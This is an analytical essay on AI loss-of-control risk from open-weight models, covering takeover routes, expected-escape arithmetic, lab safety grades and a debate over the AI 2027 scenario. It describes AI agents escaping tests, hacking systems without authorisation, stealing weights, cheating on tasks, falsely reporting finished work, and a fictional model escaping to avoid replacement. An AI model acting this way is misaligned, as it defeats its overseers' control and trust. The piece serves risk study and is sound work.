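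There is direct evidence that downloadable models have become good at hacking. In AISI's December tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed whole attacks on a simulated company. Defenders can use the same model, and the frontier labs can give them better ones. A biological attack would require laboratory equipment and people to use it, and nobody has shown that an agent could carry one out alone.

An agent could also cause a catastrophe without taking over. If it crippled the power grid, it would switch off its own chips, and if it killed most people, it would have nobody to repair them. Unless the agent had robots or human allies, an attack could bring down human institutions without giving it control of anything.

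### Human and state allies

Allies could supply most of what a rogue agent lacks, including bank accounts, buildings, legal protection and people who can act in the physical world. People have already helped agents for their own reasons. Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal about $50,000 in bitcoin, and the operator of the Matplotlib agent left it running for six days after learning what it had done. Neither agent was trying to build a following, and these cases don't show that people would stay loyal to an agent that was harming others.

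A state could give rogue agents much more compute. A fleet with 100,000 chips from a friendly government would have 10% of the compute of a million-chip lab and move at about a third of the lab's pace under the square-root assumption, or a sixth with the median exponent. The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variant of *AI 2027* by a different writer, describes a scenario with 100,000 rogue agents by November 2026, a fifth of them built for cyberwarfare and started with state resources. That month has passed without any public sign of such a population. Whoever was behind the Taiwan intrusion used agents as tools and apparently kept control of them.

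A government allied with AI agents would presumably want to keep the ability to shut them down. As long as it had that ability, the agents would be its weapon, and any harm they did would be misuse. To take over, the agents would have to make themselves too useful to shut down, or disable the shutdown mechanism without the government noticing.

### Stealing a stronger model

Stealing a frontier model's weights could close the capability gap overnight. If the rumoured size of Anthropic's Mythos is right, a few dozen rented chips could run a stolen copy, but stealing it would be much harder than running it. According to 80,000 Hours, as of May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known equivalent.

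An agent might not have to attack the lab. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, China steals a leading American model, and both governments then use it for hacking. Some copies rent servers from commercial cloud companies. Someone at one of these companies works out what is running there, copies the weights and sells access to them on the dark web. Within a month, the stronger model has replaced most of the existing rogue population. The scenario is fictional, but this weak point is plausible because every place that holds a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from.

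OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters in July, so an agent can get deep into a lab's systems, at least when it starts from the inside. No outside agent is known to have taken a frontier model's weights.

The thieves' advantage would also fade. If the lab kept working and they moved at a tenth of its pace, they would be nearly 11 months behind after a year. They would have to either steal a newer model from a lab that might have improved its security by then, or use the one they had for something decisive while it was still among the best.

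### Slow accumulation

Agents could instead stay small, avoid attention and upgrade whenever a better open-weight model comes out. Waiting would help if takeover requires a fixed level of skill, because freely available models will eventually reach it, but not if agents must be stronger than the defenders, whose models also improve. The evidence is mixed, because societies fix flaws and build defences over time but also rely on AI for more of their essential work.

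Accumulation could also happen in the open. A commenter on Segerie's post described a company that sells its agents' work at a profit, rents more and more computing power, lets the agents learn from the results and eventually has them set up their own copies. The company can still shut down any copy that malfunctions, and it loses control only if the agents win over its managers through payment, persuasion or blackmail. No single step would look like an escape, so there would be no obvious moment to intervene.

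Computer viruses can last for years, but no population of agents is known to have gained influence over years without an operator. Today's agents have not existed long enough to do so.

### The least each route would take

Nobody has measured these minimums, so the entries below are rough judgements. Agents could also combine routes, for example by using a stolen model to win over a government.

| Route | Minimum capability | Minimum resources |
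|---|---|---|
| Out-researching the labs | Doing AI research without people, and getting far more from each chip than the labs do | Hundreds of thousands of chips, or a pause at the labs that lasts for years |
| An attack that favours offence | Expert or superhuman skill in one decisive field, and a workable plan for holding power afterwards | Perhaps only a few hundred chips, but also robots or people to act in the physical world |
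| Human or state allies | Enough skill at persuasion to win allies, and at strategy to escape their control later | Little at first, then whatever the allies provide, probably including 100,000 chips or more |
| Theft of a stronger model | Hacking or deception that defeats a lab's security, and a stolen model capable of a takeover | A few dozen data-centre chips, roughly $125,000 a month, and probably more thefts later |
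| Slow accumulation | Staying solvent, undetected or tolerated for years, with goals that survive many changes of model | One rented server to begin with, and eventually control of systems that society cannot do without |

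## Weaker safeguards weighed against weaker capability

People outside the frontier labs run many agents, often carelessly, but the models they can run themselves are some months behind the best. Their carelessness makes a loss of control more likely, but such a loss is less likely to have serious consequences when the model is weaker. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how steeply an agent's chance of escaping falls as its model gets weaker.

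### Expected escapes

A simple model multiplies three numbers:

expected serious escapes per year = deployments × chance that control lapses × chance that a lapse succeeds

A deployment here is an agent, or a group of agents working together, that somebody sets running. A lapse succeeds if the agents keep running where nobody can readily stop them. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates.

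| | Frontier labs | Private deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments per year | 10 | 100,000 |
| Chance that control lapses | 1% | 20% |
| Lapses per year | 0.1 | 20,000 |
| Chance that a lapse succeeds | 50% | Unknown |
| Expected serious escapes per year | 0.05 | 20,000 × the unknown chance |

The two totals are equal when the unknown chance that a private lapse leads to an escape is 0.05 ÷ 20,000, or one in 400,000. If the chance is higher, most escapes start outside the labs. The number of deployments contributes a factor of 10,000 to the private total, while carelessness contributes a factor of 20.

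There is no public record of a private agent escaping for good, but that doesn't show that the escape rate is below break-even. If one private lapse in 6,700 led to a permanent escape, a year with 20,000 lapses would produce three escapes on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. A year with no known escapes would therefore suggest a rate below one in 6,700, assuming somebody would have noticed an escape, but the break-even rate is 60 times lower than that.

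The labs' column probably makes them look safer than they are. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, August 2026) examines three recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models acted against real systems without authorisation, one of them during testing by AISI. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes models from both companies escaping internal tests. Two lapses a year at a 50% success rate would give one expected escape a year, which moves the break-even point to one private lapse in 20,000. The 50% may be too high, since neither company has reported a copy surviving elsewhere, but two cases are too few to tell.

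### Gradual decline or sharp threshold

Suppose an escape takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. A lab's agent that completes all 20 half the time must succeed at each step about 97% of the time. A private agent would need to succeed at each step only 52% of the time to have a one-in-400,000 chance of escaping. At 80% per step, more than 1% of private lapses would lead to an escape, or about 230 escapes a year in the example. So if weaker models are just somewhat less reliable at everything, the number of private deployments far outweighs their lower reliability.

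If the model cannot do one of the steps at all, its chance of completing the whole sequence is zero, and 100,000 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Experiments so far are mixed on whether weaker models succeed less often or fail outright at some step. The small open models in Palisade's tests copied themselves in 13% to 33% of attempts, which looks like a gradual decline. But GLM-5.2 kept up with a stronger model through step 11 of AISI's simulated attack and then stalled, which looks more like a threshold.

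A threshold also protects people only until an open-weight model passes it. If the labs crossed it six months earlier, they would have a one-in-40 chance of an escape in that time, at the table's rate. If 1% of private lapses succeeded once open models had caught up, there would be 200 escapes a year. The first escape would therefore very likely come from outside the labs, even though they had the dangerous ability first.

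That assumes nobody uses the six months to prepare. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 essay, describes asking control researchers about this in August 2024. Most of them worried less about open models than about the labs, because they expected the labs' stronger models to show warning signs while there was still time to stop open releases. The essay counters that labs may keep quiet about what they find, that researchers have no agreed standard for a serious warning, and that one developer who keeps publishing can undo everyone else's restraint.

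Events since then favour the essay's view. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A more frightening incident might have a different effect if it came early enough.

### Failures that happen together

The expected number of escapes doesn't show whether they would happen one at a time or in clusters. If each private lapse had an independent one-in-400,000 chance of success, there would be roughly a 5% chance of at least one escape in a year. If there were instead a one-in-400 chance that a popular open model was just good enough for one lapse in 1,000 to succeed, the expected number would be the same, but most years would have no escapes and a rare year would have 20. A society might cope with one rogue agent every 20 years but be overwhelmed by 20 at once.

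Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

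This kind of spread is a bigger problem for labs because they put many agents on shared systems. The about 1,200 agents that Wijk and colleagues studied at OpenAI shared a message board, so it makes sense to count them as one deployment that lapsed together. Most private agents have no such contact. Moltbook is an exception, but *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tentatively found that interacting in a Moltbook environment did not make agents less safe.

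### Barten's 82%

Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, has put forward a short calculation that gives capability no protective role at all. Leading models have open-weight equals about half a year later, and Barten assumes this will also be true of the first model capable of a takeover. Somebody then strips its safeguards, so that it obeys 99% of the time even when an order is highly unethical, and tells it to take over. If the plan includes 20 steps that the model would recognise as unethical, the chance that it carries out all of them is

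0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, or 82%

The premise of weaker safeguards is realistic, since thousands of models that don't refuse requests are already available. Barten says he would worry less if making models act unethically took great effort and resources.

However, the 82% is only the chance that the model never refuses, and the plan could still fail for other reasons, such as a bank freezing an account. If each step also had a one-in-ten chance of failing for such reasons, the plan's chance of success would drop to about 10%. The number of steps is also a guess, and with 100 unethical steps, the chance that the model never refuses would be 37%.

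In another respect, the calculation overstates how much safeguards protect, because it treats a refusal as final when an operator can ask again. If a model refused half the time, an operator with one try at each of 20 steps would complete them all about once in a million attempts. With ten independent tries at each step, the operator would succeed 98% of the time. Refusals give much protection only if they are consistent, and Barten's operator has already removed that consistency.

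The operator in this story wants a takeover, so the scenario begins as misuse. In the simple model, the lapse is deliberate and its probability is close to 100%. The outcome then depends on whether the AI can take over a world in which the labs and other defenders have had better models for six months. Barten's calculation assumes that it can, so it is best read as a warning about what happens if capability is no longer the obstacle.

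### How careful the other developers are

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, had seven experts grade nine companies using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for assessing risks | Published safety framework | Answered the survey |
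|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek make some of the most capable open-weight models, and all three failed on risk assessment. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is not among the nine companies graded. The grades rest mostly on what companies disclose, so a low grade can reflect secrecy or neglect. We can also learn little from them about very small developers, since even Mistral is much larger than a start-up fine-tuning someone else's model.

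Some companies do better than their grades suggest. In late 2025 Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it could roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and that it had held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also had a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Several richer companies had made less public. However, the rollback cannot reach copies of GLM that others have downloaded. Reviewers of the 2026 index credited Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendencies to misbehave.

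A company can also publish a safety framework and do little to follow it in practice. xAI has published one, but the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. Özcan and colleagues complained in 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework. Because there is no common standard for such releases, one company can release a model after very little testing even if another would consider it too dangerous to publish.

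#### How the models behave

Tests of the models themselves make the distinction between open and closed models even less clear. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios, and in one, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using.

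OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports even higher rates for two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

Cheating on a task is very different from escaping, so these rates aren't estimates of the chance of a lapse. But they suggest that the choice of model could change that chance by a factor of ten or more, about the same as the factor assumed for carelessness in the table.

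### How private users set up their agents

A developer's grade mostly reflects what happens before release. After release, the chance of a lapse depends heavily on whoever runs the agent, and the 20% in the table is a guess about those operators. The OpenClaw users who left their control pages open to the internet show that some people take very few precautions, but not how common such people are.

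In *Agents of Chaos*, a study from Northeastern's Bau Lab, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with autonomous agents that could run commands on a computer. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, carried out destructive commands and used up resources without limit. Some reported finishing a task when the state of the machine showed they had not, which would mislead an owner who read only the reports. The study describes 11 cases, but some of the researchers were trying to cause trouble, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent fails.

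A careless setup matters less with some models. *From 8B to Frontier* tested how far a deployer's instructions change harmful behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone in all 100 runs of one scenario, even when its instructions said that every strategy was acceptable and that no human would review its actions. In a scenario about murder, DeepSeek V3.2 gave a response that the testers classed as harmful. Many hobbyists run their agents on Claude or another closed model, and the lab can cut off their access. The example should therefore count only the private deployments that use open weights, which may be far fewer than 100,000.

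Careful users of open models have limited means of protecting themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that safety reminders in an agent's instructions gave only superficial protection when its behaviour drifted as it learned from its own experience.

### Why the labs may still be the greater danger

The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, considers open-weight models the mildest of AI's serious risks. He expects the first serious incident to happen inside a frontier lab, while staff are testing a new model or using one whose power they underestimate. Open models are released after testing, and after similar closed models have been in use for some time. He thinks leaks are the real risk, because a model could leak before either has happened, and one person with access to a few terabytes of data could leak it. In 2023, Meta offered its Llama model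 only to selected researchers, and it leaked within a week.

Labs also remove their own safeguards. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* notes that many of the attacks by lab models in 2026 came from versions with their hacking safeguards switched off. In those tests, a lab was running roughly the equivalent of a hobbyist's uncensored model, but a far stronger one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* found that supervision was also minimal in ordinary work, where researchers at AI companies used agents with employee-level permissions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use.

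An escape from a lab would probably also be more dangerous, but the simple model counts every escape equally. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes a model in which uncooperative AI labour grows. People and cooperative AIs accidentally produce some of it, and it then produces more of itself and gets better at avoiding detection. On the model's central path, about a quarter of all AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes lead to a full takeover. The model's inputs are very uncertain, but an uncooperative agent inside a lab could influence the training of the next models, while one on a rented server would first have to pay for the server.

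Suppose an escaped lab agent is 1,000 times as likely as a private one to go on to take over. The break-even point then moves from one private lapse in 400,000 to one in 400, or one in 20 if labs have two lapses a year. The 1,000 is made up, but the labs' lead in computing power makes a large ratio plausible. So with today's models, private deployers may well cause more small escapes while the labs remain the more likely source of a takeover. If open-weight models became capable of a takeover, the ratio would shrink and the number of careless deployers would matter much more.

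### Whether public weights make models safer

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that open models should be significantly safer against unintended harm because anyone can examine them, as has happened with open-source software. *We Have No Plan* quotes this argument as a reason to doubt that Meta would stop publishing models.

The comparison with software is only partly right. Nobody can find a bad tendency by reading billions of weights the way a programmer can find a faulty line by reading source code. Özcan and colleagues add that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code. Outsiders can still experiment with open models. Schreiber and Goldstein, for example, were able to retrain 12 of them to see which became misaligned. EleutherAI recommends retesting old models with newer tools to estimate how much earlier tests missed. Anyone can do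 this with public weights, but outsiders can retest a closed model only if its developer keeps the old version and grants access.

When someone finds a flaw in a model, the developer can publish a corrected version. But the careless users who most need it are the least likely to switch, and a few people will prefer the old version.

Openness may do more good by helping defenders, which makes a lapse less likely to succeed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July attack after the guardrails on American closed models got in the way, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, cites the episode to criticise labs that present open models as the threat and their own guarded models as the defence. Antirez similarly argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software can miss security flaws if they are outside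 the labs' special access programmes. Labs could meet much of this need by giving more defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, but a company already under attack may not have time to apply.

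## Why most takeover scenarios begin in a frontier lab

Most takeover scenarios begin in a frontier lab because their writers expect AI to speed up AI research there. If that made progress fast enough, a model six months behind the best would hardly matter. But if progress stays closer to its present pace, outsiders could have dangerous models while the labs' lead is still small.

### Where the danger starts

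In *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* (2025), Andrew Dickson complained that three influential accounts of the next few years ignore open models or treat them as a side issue.

| Scenario | Where the danger starts | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024) | A race between the United States and China to build superintelligence | Discussed briefly, with a prediction that they will fall much further behind |
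| *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (Joshua Clymer, 2025) | OpenEye, a fictional leading lab | None, by Dickson's count |
| *AI 2027* (Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, 2025) | OpenBrain, a fictional leading lab | One in early 2026, and a later aside about activists |

Dickson was slightly wrong to write that *AI 2027* has no open models. In the scenario, several rival models match OpenBrain's previous public model in early 2026, and one of them has open weights. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model.

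After that, *AI 2027* mostly follows OpenBrain's own models, each of which helps to build the next. Agent-4 secretly works against the company but never tries to leave its data centre. Agent-4 will get to design its successor as long as OpenBrain trusts it, so it gains more by staying than by escaping.

The story also relies on other developers keeping their weights private. In July 2027, outside testers retrain Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model, on biological weapons data. The government concludes that terrorists who had its weights might well be able to destroy civilisation. Terrorists can't get much use out of the model while it runs on OpenBrain's servers. But OpenBrain's rivals are only three to nine months behind, and the scenario doesn't cover what would happen if one of them published the weights of a similar model.

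Academic-style classifications also give little attention to where a takeover starts. *Distinguishing AI Takeover Scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts scenarios mainly by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and what goals the systems have. A takeover that began with a hobbyist's agent could fit several of these categories, but the scheme wouldn't distinguish it from one that began in a lab.

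### Reasons for starting in a lab

The simplest reason is that frontier labs have the strongest models, so any ability needed for a takeover should normally appear there first. An exception would require a discovery that is cheap to copy. One commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that developers everywhere had copied "reasoning" (training models to work through a problem at length) within months of its appearance, some for less than $5,000. The commenter worried that a single good paper might one day show how to turn a mid-sized model into something close to general intelligence.

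In the commenter's own example, though, a $4,500 round of training made a tiny model competitive with frontier models only at high-school mathematics, and it remained terrible at everything else. Cheap discoveries like this are better evidence that outsiders can catch up quickly than that they will reach new capabilities first.

Scenario writers may also expect stronger AIs to police weaker ones. A commenter on *We Have No Plan* argued that the world is safer if the most powerful developers keep control of their models, even if others don't, because the controlled models can defend against the rest and compete with them for resources. Another commenter, on Dickson's later post, argued that even a misaligned AI in a lab would have no reason to hide the flaws of an open-weight rival. If the government asked it to test open models, it could remove a competitor by reporting their flaws honestly.

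A single lab is also much easier to write about. *AI 2027* combines the leading American companies into a fictional one, OpenBrain, partly to avoid singling one out. It then estimates OpenBrain's chips, researchers and rate of progress by extending existing trends. Nobody has comparable figures for thousands of hobbyists and small firms. That is a good reason to leave them out of a story, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous they are.

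A scenario with several developers may still include none outside the frontier labs. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published after its *AI 2027*, all the competing developers are frontier companies. When one company's model causes deaths, the company immediately takes it off the market, which it could not have done if people had already downloaded the weights.

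### What a takeoff does to a six-month lag

The most important argument for starting in a lab is about takeoff. Open models may be only months behind, but a month of lag represents more progress when research moves faster:

lag in ordinary progress = lag in calendar time × speed-up

At ten times the normal pace, a six-month lag equals five years of ordinary progress, which is longer than the time between the launch of ChatGPT and the end of 2026. An outsider's agent would face defenders with models at least that far ahead of its own.

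The speed-up has to apply to all of AI progress for this to work. In June 2027 of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AIs make its algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual, but its supply of chips grows at the ordinary rate. The authors assume that each contributes about half of normal progress:

overall speed-up = ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5

They round this to about five, so a six-month lag at that point equals roughly two and a half years of ordinary progress. By September the algorithmic speed-up is 50 and the overall speed-up is 25.5, so the same lag equals almost 13 years.

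Such speeds can't last. *AI 2027* gives the example of a hundredfold speed-up, at which the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 would halve every few days. After a few weeks, and perhaps five to ten halvings, research would run into diminishing returns and the cost would level off. An outside developer that stayed six months behind would reach the same level six months later. The gap is therefore decisive only if something happens during those six months that the outsider cannot undo. For example, a lab's AI might take over, or the lab might use its AI to build defences that no outside agent could beat.

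Outside developers might fall more than six months behind. At the ordinary pace of research, they would need five years to repeat what a lab did in six months at ten times that pace. To keep up, they would need to learn the lab's methods, train on its models' outputs, or use AI to speed up their own research. OpenBrain makes the first two harder by not releasing Agent-2, its January 2027 model.

### The exchange between Dickson and Kokotajlo

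Dickson's post argued that such scenarios should include open models because their risks are harder to reduce, many more people can use them, and a slowdown at the labs would give outsiders longer to cause harm before superintelligent defenders arrived. He asked how the world of *AI 2027* gets through 2027 without an AI-designed "supervirus" or a wave of drone assassinations.

Kokotajlo answered in the comments that open models wouldn't be good enough to make such a virus by themselves in that period, and that few groups wanted one. He said he would worry much more if someone could show him, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the expertise. He thought drones were irrelevant, because an assassin can steer one by hand, and a drone that steered itself would use a small image-recognition model. He also said that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion (a very fast takeoff)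 is "so long that it means irrelevance".

Another commenter objected that biology was not the only risk, because agents that could copy themselves and adapt might cause serious trouble without threatening human survival, especially if they were superhuman at hacking or persuasion.

Dickson then argued from the scenario's own dates. In the less catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, a model called Safer-3 is capable by February 2028 of planning the release of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. In the scenario, mirror life would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models were a year behind, almost anyone could have a model with the same ability by February 2029. Dickson also asked why a rogue AI with the abilities of 2027 would be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028, when careless people could be running an equally capable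 open model.

Kokotajlo replied that he and his co-authors had thought about this only a little and that he wasn't confident. A minor lab might release an equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model in 2028, although the obvious dangers might prevent the release. By then, he wrote, an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably catch any terrorists building a biological weapon. If they didn't, they would know how to stop mirror life or at least protect people from it.

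Dickson asked for surveys or papers to support the claim that open models are irrelevant. He also asked why OpenBrain never attacks the owners of these models if they are so dangerous. Kokotajlo replied that the models were irrelevant because of the speed of takeoff in *AI 2027*, and referred him to the research published with it. He had no survey and would not have trusted one, because so few people had thought seriously about the subject. He said *AI 2027* had very little space to cover attacks. He thought the AIs in the worse ending would realistically strike any rival that posed a real threat, but that probably no rival would pose one. He invited Dickson to write a three-page scenario of his own.

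In February 2026 Dickson returned to the argument in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, saying that Kokotajlo's defence requires governments, within about two years, to monitor most users of open models worldwide and intervene by force. *AI 2027* shows no such system. Dickson also doubted that one country could impose it on the others, even with superintelligent help. He found the same omission in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which warns against mass surveillance and never mentions open models.

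#### How much depends on the year

Kokotajlo's defence works differently in the two endings. In the worse one, the superintelligences are misaligned, so an outside agent that appears in 2028 is too late to start the takeover. In the better one, people control the superintelligences and can use them for protection against such an agent. Both endings require superintelligence to arrive before open models become dangerous.

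The AI 2027 scenario leaves little time for a takeover to start outside the frontier labs. Agent-2 exists by January 2027, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection if it escaped. Superintelligence arrives that December. If open models lag by a year, one as good as Agent-2 would appear in January 2028, a month after superintelligence. With the lags of four to ten months that researchers measured in 2026, it would appear between May and November 2027.

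Those lags are measured from a model's public release, though, and OpenBrain never releases Agent-2. Outsiders might need longer to match a model they could not study. Even so, changing one assumption by a few months is enough for rogue agents to appear in the story before the superintelligences that are supposed to stop them.

### "Mainly a labs problem"

In *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, Dickson had already raised four objections to a related view, which he called "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem". On this view, open models will catch up, but the labs will see the danger first and the world will stop open releases in time.

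A lab might not tell anyone. In early 2025 Anthropic's safety policy probably had the strongest disclosure commitments of any lab, but in it Anthropic promised to publish test summaries only for models it had deployed, not for those still in development. OpenAI's late disclosure of its agents' attack on Hugging Face somewhat supports this objection.

Experts might also disagree about whether a warning was serious. Dickson noted that researchers had already argued over experiments in which models schemed, or secretly pursued goals their users hadn't given them. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, who had watched experts fail to agree on the plain text of a California bill, SB 1047, and doubted they would quickly agree on anything more confusing.

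Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro after the Hugging Face attack suggests that even a convincing warning might not stop every developer. Dickson argued that releasing one powerful open model is roughly as dangerous as releasing every model of that class openly.

Finally, governments had made no commitment to step in. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and an industry alliance that included IBM and Meta fiercely opposed SB 1047, even though its rules affecting open models were fairly modest. Dickson inferred that governments were unlikely to agree on anything stricter within a year.

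These objections make it doubtful that anyone would use the warning well, but they give no reason to expect dangerous abilities to appear outside the labs first.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that people can sometimes bring out new abilities in an open model long after its release, which is another problem and may be the hardest to fix. Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply turn it into a reasoning model by training it on 1,000 worked examples, which had not been possible when it came out. So if a government waited for a lab's warning before banning new releases, a model already on thousands of computers could still gain the dangerous ability.

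### Whether a takeoff has begun

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI was doing a lot of AI research work but not yet making progress many times faster. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the long-term trend, but the company attributed this to extra computing power and investment in its organisation.

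Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more impressed in an interview published on November 29. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both accounts can be true. AI might do much of the work while progress stays steady because each advance is harder than the last, or the speed-up might have come after the period covered by the October report's data. The October report is better evidence about pace, though, because it uses measurements taken over time.

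AI also struggled with the creative part of research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether they could have invented it.

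*AI 2027* projected a larger speedup from AI by this point. In the scenario, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster with AI's help in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Google DeepMind may not be typical of the leading labs, and there are signs of faster progress elsewhere. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the top score among closed models rose about twice as fast between April and November 2026 as in the eight months before. More computing power could explain some or all of that acceleration. Even if it came entirely from AI's help with research, a six-month lag would equal only a year of progress at the earlier pace.

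In a 2026 update, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *AI 2027* puts a similar milestone in March 2027, more than a year earlier than he now expects.

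None of this settles how fast a takeoff would go once it started. Research could speed up only slightly while people still have to do an essential part of it, then accelerate sharply once AI can do that part too.

### Which takeoffs are too fast for outsiders

*AI 2027* describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything in about a year. It considers a pace up to five times faster or slower plausible. The table applies that range to open models that stay six months behind.

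| Length of takeoff | The best open model when superintelligence arrives | Chance that a takeover starts outside |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 months | As good as a lab's model from before the takeoff began | Negligible |
| 1 year | As good as a lab's model from halfway through | Small, though rogue agents could do damage |
| 5 years | As good as a lab's model from four and a half years in | Too large to ignore |

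If the takeoff is shorter than the lag between frontier and open models, no open model takes part in it. Rogue agents could still exist, but they would run on models from before the takeoff, and a lab's AI would determine the outcome before the rogue agents could improve.

In a one-year takeoff, outsiders would spend the second half of the year using models from the first half. In *AI 2027*, the model at the halfway point is Agent-3, which writes code better than any person. Agents that good might spread widely and be very hard to remove. But they would face AI that was improving faster than they were, so they would be more likely to cause a crisis than to take over.

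In a five-year takeoff, outsiders would have years of access to dangerous models not far behind the best, and for most of that time no army of superintelligences would exist. The labs would still have far more computing power, but scenario writers could no longer dismiss open models just because they were six months behind. The same is true if AI becomes dangerous at its ordinary pace, without a takeoff.

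The length of the lag could change as well. If labs kept their best models and methods secret, open models might fall two years behind, and even a one-year takeoff would end before they caught up. If someone leaked a lab's weights halfway through the takeoff, outsiders would catch up immediately.

### Scenarios that start elsewhere

Alvin Ånestrand's *Rogue Replication Timeline* keeps most of the assumptions of *AI 2027* but changes where the rogue AIs come from. In early 2026, a lab develops the first model able to survive on its own. No model escapes until about six months later, when a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable one. Some people then run it carelessly, and others deliberately release it with cryptocurrency and instructions to copy itself.

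Ånestrand divides the resulting agents by purpose. About 70% try to make money, and many of them keep sending a share to the people who launched them even though nobody can stop them any more. Another 20% work in cyberwarfare, 7% have various other goals such as spreading a message, and 3% are destructive. The destructive group stays small because governments and AI companies go after it first.

The population of agents grows from 100,000 to about a million in early 2027, mostly because a stolen OpenBrain model leaks and replaces the weaker ones. Governments make cloud companies check their customers' identities, but many agents evade the checks by hacking or by paying people to help. A commenter thought the story underestimated how many human followers the agents might gather. The reply was that the leaked model was too large for the population to exceed a few million copies.

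Even here, the outsiders don't take over. Ånestrand described the agents of mid-2026 as "too dumb" to have a major effect in *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, written while planning the story. They matter mainly because they frighten governments. The gravest threat comes in October 2027, when Agent-4 learns that OpenBrain plans to replace it and escapes from the lab. After more than a year of crises, the United States and China cooperate to build an aligned superintelligence, which negotiates a settlement with Agent-4's successor.

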